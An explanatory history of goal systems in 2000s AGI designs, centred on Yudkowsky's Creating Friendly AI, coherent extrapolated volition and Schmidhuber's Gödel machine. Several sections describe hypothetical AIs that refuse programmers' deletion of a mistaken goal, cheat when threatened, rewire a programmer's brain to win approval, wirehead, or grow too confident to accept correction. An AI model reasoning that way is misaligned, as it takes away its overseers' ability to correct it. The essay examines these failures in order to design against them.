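# Goal systems in the AGI designs of the 2000s and the early arguments about AI risk

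## What a goal system is, and who was designing AGI in the 2000s

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can handle a wide range of problems instead of one. AI research began with a similar aim. According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online guide to the field by an AGI designer, most researchers turned to particular domains and special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 2000s a few small groups returned to the older aim. Their designs existed largely on paper, though a few were partly implemented in working code. These groups had to decide what a machine that could work on almost anything should aim at, a question a chess programmer can leave alone.

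A goal system is the part of an AGI design that holds the machine's goals and determines how they steer its actions. Early writers on the dangers of AGI based their arguments on goal systems, and many assumed that an advanced AI would try to maximize one fixed thing. Whether the designs of the 2000s fit that assumption depends on their details, and first on what it means for a machine to have a goal.

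### Goals in the machine and goals in the observer's description

A household thermostat is the usual example. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes one that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. Anyone watching would say that its goal is 73, but the device contains only these two switching rules, and the number 73 appears in neither. The goal is the observer's summary of what the two rules do together.

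Suppose the owner replaces it with a cleverer controller that stores an entry, "73 degrees by seven in the morning", and a model of how fast the house warms up. The controller searches for a boiler schedule whose predicted result matches the entry. The goal is now explicit, meaning that it is a separate item that the rest of the program uses. Changing the entry to 65 changes every later schedule, with no other edits to the code. Yudkowsky calls what the old controller does goal-oriented behaviour and what the new one does goal-oriented cognition. Cognition, in his sense, requires representing both the desired and the actual state, and choosing actions by their predicted results.

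Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour can go wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer concludes that it is aiming at 67 and correctly predicts that it will add 3 to 64. But the machine then adds 8 to 61, when reaching 67 requires adding 6. It had a separate reflex for each number, and the one for 61 happened to be bad. An explicit goal is a more reliable basis for predicting what a system will do in a new case, provided the rest of the program actually uses it.

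The line is less sharp than the thermostat example suggests. Yudkowsky warns that a box labelled "Goal B" in his diagrams need not correspond to a data structure, and may stand for "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". He also thinks one could locate a person's ultimate goals in their stated philosophy, in their emotions, or in pain and pleasure, with no clear way to choose.

### Top-level goals, subgoals and planning

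A top-level goal, which Yudkowsky calls a "supergoal", is one that the system values for its own sake. A subgoal is one that the system pursues because it expects doing so to serve another goal. For example, a person opens a car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money.

In the scheme Yudkowsky sketches, the system calculates the value of each subgoal in such a chain from the value of the goal above it. If doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, the difference is 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then has 83% of that value, or 12.29. If something further up the chain loses value and A drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's value automatically falls to 8.35. In principle, a system with enough computing power could do without subgoals and compare every possible action by its expected effect on the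 top-level goals, but subgoals reduce the computation needed. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, for example, scored positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces matter in chess only because they help a player win.

Most of this came from older planning programs. The best known was the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, which took a stated goal, such as a solved puzzle, and broke it into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, judge that basic procedure "probably necessary" for a mind that plans, and say the program could solve so little because it was rigid and unable to learn. After Yudkowsky (2001) defined supergoal and subgoal in *Re: ethics is knowable*, a message to a mailing list, Hal Finney asked him whether he was giving idiosyncratic meanings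 to terms already in wide use in AI.

### Utility and expected utility

A goal like "73 degrees by seven" sorts outcomes into successes and failures. It gives no help when every option carries some risk of failure, or when success has a price. A utility function does more. It is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. (For any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency, a theorem guarantees that such a function exists.) The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action:

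EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action for which this figure is highest.

The heating controller could have a utility function that covers both warmth and cost. The function assigns 10 to a warm house at seven o'clock with a small bill, 7 to a warm house with a large bill, 2 to a cold house with a small bill, and 0 to a cold house with a large bill. The controller can light the boiler at five, which costs more and almost always warms the house in time, or at six, which is cheap and works half the time on a cold day.

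| Action | Warm at seven | Cold at seven | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at five | 95% × 7 | 5% × 0 | 6.65 |
| Start at six, cold day | 50% × 10 | 50% × 2 | 6.00 |
| Start at six, mild day | 80% × 10 | 20% × 2 | 8.40 |

On a cold day the controller starts at five. If the forecast turns mild and the later start's chance of success rises to 80%, it waits until six. Only its beliefs have changed, not its preferences. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that desires a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it will set the sponge on fire.

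There is a second way of setting up the same idea, which matters for the designs that came out of Switzerland. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, imagines a robot that receives, at each moment t of a life lasting until T, an input from its surroundings and also a number r, its reward. He defines utility as the total reward the robot can expect from then on:

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤ t) ],

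where h(≤ t) is the whole history of inputs, actions and rewards so far. The averaging is already inside the definition, so Schmidhuber's "utility" corresponds to expected utility in the heating example. The numbers also arrive from outside as a signal, where the heating controller works them out from its own picture of the house. Schmidhuber holds that a reward function can encode any formal problem or sequence of problems, and he counts hunger, pain and pleasure among the rewards of living things. On that view the designer has one thing to choose, the reward, and the rest is a matter of maximising it well.

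### Explicit goals, a fixed ranking, and maximisation

A machine can have goals without maximising a utility function, though the two ideas are easily confused. Saying that a machine maximises its utility function combines three separate claims. The first is that it has explicit goals. The second is that it has a single ranking of all outcomes that does not change over time, so that for any two states of the world it either prefers one or is indifferent. The third is that it always takes the action it expects to do best by that ranking.

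The heating controller can satisfy the claim about explicit goals and fail the other two. Suppose it stores two goals, "warm by seven" and "keep the bill down", and a rule to serve whichever goal it has neglected longer. On Monday it lights the boiler early. On Tuesday, with the same weather and fuel price, it lets the house stay cold because it has now neglected the bill longer. Anyone can read both goals in its memory, but Monday's choice ranks warmth above savings and Tuesday's reverses that order. The controller has no single ranking of outcomes, so it has nothing to maximise.

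A single ranking can still fit the controller's behavior if Monday's cold house and Tuesday's cold house count as different outcomes, because on Tuesday it was the turn to put the bill first. But distinguishing outcomes this way would also produce a ranking for an adding machine or a coin-tossing machine, so it doesn't help predict what the controller will do next.

A program with a fixed ranking doesn't have to maximise either. If it uses the utility numbers from the table again but accepts the first schedule it finds with an expected utility above 6, it tries the five o'clock start, gets 6.65, and stops. On a mild morning, it never checks the six o'clock start, which would have scored 8.40. Programs that must act on a deadline often work this way because they don't have time to check every option.

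AGI designers often included maximisation in their definition of intelligence, which is different from building it into a machine. Pennachin and Goertzel favour definitions in which intelligence is the maximisation of some quantity by a system interacting with its environment, and they add that such definitions concern "what, not how" and don't specify how the system works inside. Wang's page includes a similar statement from Marcus Hutter's work, that one can express nearly every known aspect of intelligence as the pursuit of goals and, in stricter terms, as the maximisation of a utility function. This is a claim about how theorists can describe intelligence, and such a description may fit a system only for a while, as the observer's description of the adding machine did.

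Hutter's own theoretical agent, AIXI, goes further than the description, because maximisation is its mechanism. It weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. AIXI is impossible to run, since the calculation would need infinite computing power.

### Why self-modification made goals a pressing question

Self-modification means a system rewriting its own program, possibly including its goals. Modest versions existed well before 2000. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, used rules of thumb that could alter themselves, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, complained that later projects had made almost no use of the technique. He wanted a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve all of its own code, then use the improvements to find more.

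When a human programmer revises software, the programmer judges what counts as an improvement. A program that revises itself has to contain a standard for making that judgment. The old thermostat has no such standard, so if a rewrite changed its 74 to 80, its two rules would provide no basis for judging the change. The controller can evaluate a rewrite by predicting the temperature of the house under the new program and comparing it with its stored entry. This was a strong practical argument for explicit goals.

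A rewrite is harder to evaluate when it changes the goal. A new version of the controller whose only goal was to keep the boiler off would meet that goal but fail the current one, "warm by seven". The controller has to judge the change by the goals it has when it decides, so it would reject this one. Yudkowsky built on this idea, arguing that a feature of a self-modifying AI lasts only if the AI's current goal system justifies it. His example is an AI whose fast sorting routine is replaced with a slow one, and which puts the fast one back as soon as it notices. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses a formal version of the same test, since it rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite will increase utility.

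This argument requires less of the utility picture than it may seem to. A controller with separate goals for warmth and cost could adopt only rewrites that help one goal without harming the other. It would then have a usable standard for judging rewrites without a complete ranking of them. But it would have to reject every rewrite that trades a little warmth for a large saving, and a designer who wants a way to evaluate every possible rewrite will need something closer to a full utility function.

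All this was more urgent to Yudkowsky than to some of his colleagues because he thought the most likely course was a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it. He advised designers to plan for one lasting "weeks or hours". In that case the AI would use its initial goals to judge a long series of rewrites of itself before any human could step in. If the rise took decades, people would have time to notice a bad goal and fix it.

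### The designers

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI published his *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI whose actions benefit humans and which stays that way as it improves itself. At the IDSIA research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber approached AGI mathematically. They began with procedures that are provably optimal if one ignores limits on computing power, then looked for versions that a real machine could run. Ben Goertzel's Novamente, the successor to an earlier system called Webmind, combined roughly two dozen cognitive processes, about a quarter of them logical. In 2008 its code gave rise to the open-source project OpenCog, which SIAI helped to fund. Pei Wang, who developed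 the reasoning system NARS, took the opposite approach to Hutter and defined intelligence as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that Hutter's AIXI is not intelligent by this definition.

These people knew one another's work. Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) edited the volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, which has chapters on all of these approaches, and around 40 researchers came to a workshop in the same year. The first meeting of a conference series, AGI-08 (2008), took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March. Wang and Goertzel edited its proceedings with Stan Franklin of that university. The workshop papers in the proceedings include one on OpenCog, one by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, and "The Basic AI Drives" by Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems of almost any design would tend to become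 utility maximisers. None of the designers had a working AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in their introduction to the 2006 book that none of the approaches in it had been "terribly successful yet".

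## Creating Friendly AI (2001): one top-level goal from which all others derive

*Creating Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's near-book-length design for an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. He divided the work into three parts: content, which is getting particular decisions right; acquisition, which is being able to learn what counts as Friendly; and structure, which is wanting to learn it. Every AI project has to give its program skills and ways of learning, so he thought only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI. He designed the goal system to solve it.

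Yudkowsky adopted a working assumption about what Friendliness requires, which he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people have not agreed to, and it should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He expected programmers to get parts of this wrong. The goal system therefore had to meet two conflicting requirements, keeping the AI aimed at Friendliness through any number of rewrites and letting people correct its idea of what Friendliness is.

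### How value flows back along predictions

Friendliness is the only top-level goal in the design. The other goals have value only because they serve it, so it doesn't need to outrank them. Self-improvement, for instance, is a subgoal. The AI predicts that improving itself will produce a more effective AI later, and that a more effective AI, if it is still Friendly, will do people more good. If either prediction failed, the AI would have no reason to improve itself.

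The arithmetic of A and E works the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, A tends to lead to a further goal, B. When the mind's valuation of B changes to 10, A's desirability drops from 23.75 to 19, as one would expect if, say, A led to B 95% of the time and B had been worth 15. E, which has an 83% chance of leading to A, then falls from 12.29 to 8.35 without anyone editing its entry. If A's desirability fell below the 8.94 of not-A, the mind would choose not-A, and E would become undesirable.

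In this system, calling an event desirable means only predicting that it tends to lead to the top-level goal. Value usually passes down the whole chain of subgoals, but not always. Suppose the goal is to please Anna, a cake usually pleases her, and a certain walnut recipe reliably produces a cake. If Anna is allergic to walnuts, the recipe never pleases her, so a system that reasons properly gives it no value, even though each link looks sound by itself.

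In Yudkowsky's design, the AI values curiosity only as far as it predicts that curiosity will serve Friendliness, so there is no separate "interest" that could grow by itself and take over. People often asked him what would happen if the AI came to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness. He thought the question made sense only for humans, in whom the pleasure of solving a puzzle can grow into a separate motive.

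He also concluded from this that programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a top-level goal for the AI. For example, programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time on long-term self-improvement. He told them to work out why they wanted this and give the AI that reason, which is that a stronger Friendly AI would help more people later, rather than make self-improvement a top-level goal with a very high value. An AI given only the subgoal would pursue it without regard for the goals it was meant to serve. He illustrated this with an AI whose only top-level goal is to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It converts the solar system into computing hardware to find the proof, although the people who want the proof also want people to survive to read it.

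An AI with this goal system is effectively an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky wrote that its ideal should be to compare all actions without using subgoals. He made it a maximiser deliberately, because he wanted a "clean" goal system and thought people were good at finding excuses for messy ones. He considered cleanliness optional in ordinary AI work. The design therefore shows that someone could propose such a machine, but it is not evidence that an AI designed differently would come to resemble one.

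### Would every real AI need goals?

Yudkowsky did make one claim about AIs in general: "Any real-world AI will employ goal-oriented cognition." He gave two reasons.

Yudkowsky began with an AI that has no goals and takes the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could modify itself, its incoherent choices would soon wreck it or bring it to a halt. This is a fair objection to alphabetical order, but hardly anyone would build such a machine, and many procedures lie between arbitrary choice and full planning. Yudkowsky described one himself. In his story of early evolution, a single-celled blob does best at 80 degrees. One mutation makes it turn away from anything above 83 degrees, and later mutations lower that figure to 81 and add a reflex against cold. The blob ends up behaving coherently, staying close to 80 degrees, without an internal image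 of that temperature or any goal-oriented cognition.

However, a blob can do only one thing, while an AGI must handle situations that nothing has prepared it for, where reflexes fail. This leads to Yudkowsky's other reason, which is that, as far as anyone knows, a mind can behave coherently only by modelling the world and the results of its actions. The evidence is human beings, the one clear case of general intelligence, who do model the results of their actions. But they also follow rules that they don't store as subgoals of anything, such as leaving for the airport half an hour early whether or not the trip seems to need it. Yudkowsky thought one could justify that habit as a subgoal, since losing half an hour is better than missing a flight, but conceded that the mind may not represent it that way. He called the human goal system a "godawful mess". The human case therefore supports planning,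 but not a single top-level goal, and still less a fixed ranking of all outcomes.

The argument about self-modification is stronger, but it applies to fewer machines. An AI that can rewrite any part of itself might well damage itself if its choices conflicted, while other AIs could tolerate a good deal of inconsistency, as people do. Yudkowsky did not treat his claim as a law. He wrote that if choosing in alphabetical order somehow produced an AI that was Friendly and stayed so, it would be an excellent decision system.

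### Subgoals that many goals share

Yudkowsky called subgoals convergent if they would arise in AIs with very different top-level goals. Several years later, Omohundro based his account of AI "drives" on a similar observation. The clearest example is becoming more effective, because a more capable AI can achieve more of almost any goal. Yudkowsky argued that, strictly, such an AI needs only some effective entity with the same goals to exist, so another AI with an identical goal system arriving from the star Aldebaran would serve just as well. The AI keeps itself alive because that is a simple way to ensure that at least one such entity exists. Humans, by contrast, fear death whether or not their survival helps anything they care about.

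He sorted the convergent subgoals into those that designers could use and those that they should prevent. The useful ones were self-enhancement, curiosity, and some equivalent of the human sense of beauty. Designers would not have to add these as separate goals, since a Friendly AI would adopt them because they help it to be Friendly. He listed two to avoid:

- preserving the current top-level goals, which would stop anyone from correcting them;
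- breaking down human bodies, along with all other matter in the solar system, for "computronium", meaning matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible.

Yudkowsky noted that even a very small gain from the last of the solar system's matter would be enough reason for an AI to use it, if nothing in the AI's goals gave value to the way things are arranged now. This conclusion depends heavily on the AI being a maximiser, which continues as long as any gain is left. A program that accepts the first plan above some threshold would stop once it had enough hardware to reach the threshold.

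An AI with the top-level goal of shutting itself down would not try to survive, and one that could permanently achieve its goal would have no reason to exist afterwards. Yudkowsky wondered whether the second AI would go quiet, fix on some leftover subgoal, or act at random, in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". He concluded that the usual convergent subgoals arise only if the AI's goal needs constant maintenance or the AI can fulfil it more completely by maintaining it.

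This exception is limited. Until the AI achieves its one-time goal, it needs survival and resources as much as any other AI does. Afterwards, an AI that is 99.9% sure it succeeded can still raise its expected score by checking, and a maximiser with no other use for its time would keep checking.

Yudkowsky did not consider convergent subgoals a "killer problem" for Friendly AI. A subgoal gets all its value from the top-level goal, however many other goals would also produce it. Converting people into hardware would serve most goals, but it would defeat Friendliness, so a Friendly AI would give it no value. This reasoning is sound if the AI already has the right top-level goal. Yudkowsky acknowledged that condition, and gave the pull towards total conversion as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly. His approach therefore depended entirely on getting one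 goal right, in a machine that he said would try to keep whatever goal it had.

### Why an AI would defend a mistaken goal

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can force a goal on an AI that can rewrite all of its own code. Suppose a programmer adds a routine that makes the AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. A young AI would believe it, but a mature one that could examine its own beliefs would find the routine and remove it as a fault. Yudkowsky expected the same to happen to built-in prohibitions like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, unless the AI's own goals gave it a reason to keep them. He thought its goals often would. A Friendly AI asked about another new and untested AI would recommend safeguards, and it should accept the same safeguards for itself because it is new and untested too.

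A Friendly AI would also have no wish to make itself unFriendly, because it would judge the change by the goals it has now. The trouble is that the same reasoning protects bad goals. In his example an AI has three top-level goals, G1, G2 and G3, and regards them as correct by definition. A programmer decides that G3 was a mistake and tries to delete it. The AI compares two futures. If it allows the deletion, a later version of itself will work for G1 and G2, which fulfils two of its three current goals. If it refuses, the later version will work for all three. It refuses. (He noted that threatening to destroy the AI might make it rational for the AI to change its goals, but that it would do better still to cheat if it could get away with it.)

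Yudkowsky showed in a short comic dialogue how adding a higher goal, such as keeping the programmer satisfied with the goal system, would fail to fix this. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and the AI prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. He adds the higher goal. The AI then concludes that his satisfaction was the real goal all along, and that the surest way to achieve it is to rewire his brain so that he approves. The new goal is as fixed as the one it replaced, and the AI follows it just as literally.

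### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky's solution, which he called external reference semantics, was to treat the AI's stored description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside the AI, not as a definition. Changing the description would therefore not change what Friendliness is, just as changing the AI's picture of the sky would not change the sky.

*Creating Friendly AI* compares three ways an AI could understand its own goal. In the first, the AI aims at whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness", so it could replace the stored content with something easy and count itself successful, a failure known as wireheading. In the second, it aims at the particular description it has stored, which would prevent this cheating but would also lead the AI to defend the description against its programmers. In the third, it aims at the real thing that the description approximates.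 Editing the description would then bring the AI no closer to its goal, and a programmer's correction would be useful information about that goal.

This brings probability into the goal. If a plan has a 90% chance of matching the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, then the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This extra doubt usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it lowers the score of every option alike. It matters when an action would stop the AI from learning more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Friendliness may be either X or Y. The AI has a 90% chance of picking the right one if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Asking gives better odds whether X or Y is true, so the AI chooses to ask even though it doesn't know what the answer will be.

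Yudkowsky warned that a designer could attach numbers to several top-level goals, have certain events raise or lower them, and wrongly call them probabilities. If nothing outside the system makes one number more accurate than another, the numbers are only weights. He wrote, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." In that case, the AI's real goal would be the events that change the weights, such as certain keystrokes, which it could produce itself.

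### What one sentence from a programmer can do

The programmers are the AI's first source of information about Friendliness. Yudkowsky used the term "programmer affirmation" for a statement they type that the AI cannot yet check. The AI weighs it by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In his example, the programmers affirm that curiosity leads to discoveries, which the AI initially considers only 10% likely. He asked the reader to picture 100,000 possible worlds, divided according to what is true and what the programmer says. He admitted that he had made up the figures.

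| | Programmer says it does | Programmer says it doesn't | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity leads to discoveries | 9,000 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| It does not | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 | 90,000 |

If the programmer says that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI's confidence that this is true rises from 10% to 99.90%, because the programmer says it in 9,009 of the worlds and it is true in 9,000 of those. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that curiosity does not lead to discoveries rises from 90% to 95.24%, because a programmer is more likely to mention a useful rule than a useless one.

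The affirmation is strong evidence almost entirely because the 9 is so small. It is small because the AI believes a programmer would almost never say such a thing if it were false. If the AI thought programmers made this mistake in 5% of the relevant worlds, the 9 would become 4,500, and the same sentence would raise its belief to only about 67%.

The same calculation applies to the top-level goal. In one example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. When the programmer says that it is unFriendly, the AI's estimate that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. An AI that holds its goals as hypotheses can reverse its judgment after one statement from the programmer, whereas the AI with G1, G2 and G3 would have resisted.

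The design depends on the AI trusting its programmers, and its first reason to trust them is that they told it to. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular but thought it did little harm, because the AI could test the programmers' claims. If they claim 99% confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 prove true, the AI will learn to read their "99%" as 95%. The programmers cannot remove a doubt the AI has formed independently by assuring it that they are trustworthy, since untrustworthy people would say the same. If the AI learns from elsewhere that there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are badly deluded about their own reliability, nothing they type will raise its confidence in what they tell it above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would be far worse than an honest error. An AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic might have to discard almost everything they had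 taught it, including the reasons for being Friendly, a collapse Yudkowsky called a philosophical crisis.

### From the programmers' words to their reasons

If an AI relies on what its programmers tell it about Friendliness, it will eventually ask how they know. Yudkowsky's provisional answer was shaper/anchor semantics. A shaper is a cause behind someone's moral judgements, which may be a principle, such as the equality of persons, or a deeper habit of thought, such as requiring a reason for treating people differently. He imagined somebody proposing that a Friendly AI give only half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most listeners would reject this at once, without consulting any rules, because a surname's first letter could not justify it. He wanted the AI to acquire whatever produces that reaction, so that it could reject such proposals when no programmer was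 there to ask.

An AI that knows its programmers' reasons for a goal can correct their mistakes. Elsewhere in the book he described a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from the left-hand party tells the AI that cars should drive on the left, but the facts show that this causes more crashes. The AI can keep the goal of fewer accidents, reject the factual error and have cars drive on the right.

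An anchor is a judgement that people make without being able to say why, which the AI records together with the assumption that it has further causes still to find. If the programmers forbid something and their argument turns out to be bad, the AI considers that they may have had a good reason they failed to express, and looks for it instead of simply dropping the prohibition.

Yudkowsky thought an AI would need very little prompting to start guessing at its programmers' reasons. He imagined a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each car to its destination at 40 miles an hour. After about four thousand such statements, they come to another car and say "39", but with a stated confidence of only 0.001%. The AI would still think 40 more likely. He hoped to build on this tiny amount of independence from the programmers. Eventually, he thought, two AIs taught by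 people with different philosophies should end up much closer to each other than their teachers were.

He saw a serious problem with timing, because reasoning about the causes of moral beliefs takes a great deal of intelligence. He admitted that an AI's grasp of shapers might still be "basically useless" when a hard takeoff first became possible. Yet according to a summary of the book on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, a well-understood network of shapers has to be in place by the time a hard takeoff is even remotely possible. The same summary mentions a stopgap, the "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to delay its takeoff until they catch up. Safety would then depend on the AI's willingness to wait, which the shaper network was partly meant to ensure.

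The last layer, causal validity semantics, has the AI treat each line of its own code only as evidence that a human once thought it a good idea. Yudkowsky wrote that putting a craving for ice cream in the source code would work no better than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream". Someone who means to type "friendly" but sees "frq" on the screen deletes the q, because a stray cause has come between the intention and the result. A programming mistake is also a stray cause, between what the programmers meant and what the AI does. According to the Alignment Forum summary, this layer was meant to let the AI recover from errors in the idea of shapers and anchors itself, or in the basic design of its goal system.

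The scheme is most vulnerable when the AI judges its own code, because it must do so using code that people also wrote. Yudkowsky granted that some of this circularity might be impossible to remove, and asked only that the goal system as a whole pass its own examination. But a badly wrong goal system could also pass, so he was relying on a core of motives that were good from the start and could repair any number of surface errors.

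### How far this departs from a fixed utility function

A small example shows the difference between a fixed goal and an uncertain one. An AI is 90% sure that its description of Friendliness is correct. Under that description, a bold plan scores 10 and a cautious plan scores 6. There is a 10% chance that a different description is correct, under which the bold plan is a disaster and scores −100, while the cautious plan still scores 6.

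If its first description is fixed as its utility function, the AI picks the bold plan, which scores 10 against the cautious plan's 6. If it treats the description as a hypothesis, the bold plan's expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so it picks the cautious one. If it can ask programmers who always know the answer, it can carry out the bold plan when that is safe and the cautious one when it isn't, for an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Asking scores 3.6 points more than caution, so the AI's goal would lead it to protect its communication with the programmers.

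The uncertain AI still maximises. In symbols, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(d) × EU(a | d), summed over all descriptions d,

where P(d) is the probability that description d is right and EU(a | d) is the expected utility of the action if it is. So *Creating Friendly AI* keeps the explicit goal and keeps the maximising, and gives up the idea that the machine's working ranking of outcomes never changes. What stays fixed is the thing that the descriptions are about.

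The formula also reveals a weakness. If the AI became 99.99% sure of its first description, the bold plan would score 9.989 and asking first 9.9996, a gain of about 0.01. If the inconvenience of asking lowered the score by more than this, the AI would go ahead without consulting the programmers. An AI built this way accepts correction because it is unsure, so the more it learns, the less reason it has to accept correction. This is harmless if it has learned the right thing, but if a design flaw has made it sure of the wrong thing, the programmers can no longer count on correcting it when they need to.

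### Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the later verdict

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled realising at about twenty that the programmers might not get the AI's morality right the first time. He then saw that a self-modifying maximiser with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function", and set out to design a correctable one. He explained that he hadn't used those terms at the time because he knew the mathematics but not the standard names, and had invented "silly names" of his own. This account is the clearest explanation of what the three kinds of semantics were for. He assumed that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function, and he saw a constant one as the danger to design against.

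Yudkowsky later wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close". He didn't list the errors, but some can be guessed from what changed. The 2001 book relies on programmers to tell the AI about Friendliness and on the AI to infer the reasons behind their words. In 2004 he left the programmers' opinions out of the goal and based it on humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky explained the new goal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but he wants box B in the sense that matters to someone trying to help him, which Yudkowsky called his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and should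 act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Goertzel later proposed an alternative.

A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need much firmer agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. The further it had to extrapolate from what people think today, the less influence the result should have, especially if it called for positive action. If the results were too chaotic to use, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way.

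Yudkowsky kept his 2001 concern with correction when he described CEV as only an "initial dynamic", a process for the programmers to start with. Its first task is to ask what process people would like to have in its place, which may be nothing like CEV. The same concern changed his mind about individual volition, which in 2001 he had suspected might be the only part of Friendliness that matters. For CEV he wanted the first process to be collective, because humanity together could decide to let every individual go their own way, while an AI that began by granting each person a separate wish would leave nobody able to change the rules.

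Yudkowsky conceded that his 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, allowed terrible outcomes. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they could vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out in the code because that would take the decision away from humanity. The programmers could decline to run the process or switch it off before the final launch, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they were not to keep adjusting the process until they liked the result. The paper was provisional: he marked parts of it as obsolete two days after writing them, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

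Yudkowsky's view of how AI projects would go wrong also changed. In 2001 he had written that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" would lead anyone to make the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's sole top-level goal. By 2004 he expected much the same disaster from brilliant and well-meaning university researchers, and he no longer thought that somebody had to write the fatal goal down. An AI trained to make humans smile, he wrote, might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *Creating Friendly AI* had treated the utility function, under another name, as something that a careful programmer would build. He now suggested that a machine might pick one up in training without anyone having chosen it, but he gave no argument that training would produce one.

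## The Gödel machine (2003): a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove a gain in utility

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about what an AI should aim at and how people could correct that aim. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) instead describes a program that takes any goal its users can write as a formula. The program may change every line of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the change will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

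The design grew out of AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, which replans in every cycle of action, input and reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overstate their own expected reward. In every cycle it then runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the one that rates itself highest. Even if l is only 100 bits, there could be 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. Schmidhuber objected that Hutter had hard-wired this procedure, so the agent could never shorten it and would always carry a constant slowdown, which he put at typically far more than 10^1000. He wanted a machine that could rewrite any part of its own software.

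### The parts of the machine

The Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs for a single lifetime of steps numbered 1 to T. Its initial software has two parts that share the computing time. The problem solver interacts with the outside world. It can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or even AIXI(t,l), and Schmidhuber expects it to be far from optimal. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, including the proof searcher itself.

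The machine needs premises to prove anything about its own future. Its programmers supply these as axioms, which it accepts as true without proof.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | A counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps |
| Reward | What computing and acting cost, and which inputs count as reward | The total rises by 3 whenever two particular bits read "11" |
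| Environment | What the designers know about how the surroundings react | The surroundings follow some unknown but computable probability distribution |
| Initial state | The memory at the start, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 read "010" at step 1 |
| Utility | The overall goal | Maximise expected future reward |

The designers add the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory. The machine's premises include its own program, so it can prove theorems about what that program will do. Schmidhuber answers the objection that a program containing a full description of itself would be circular by pointing out that programs that print their own text already exist.

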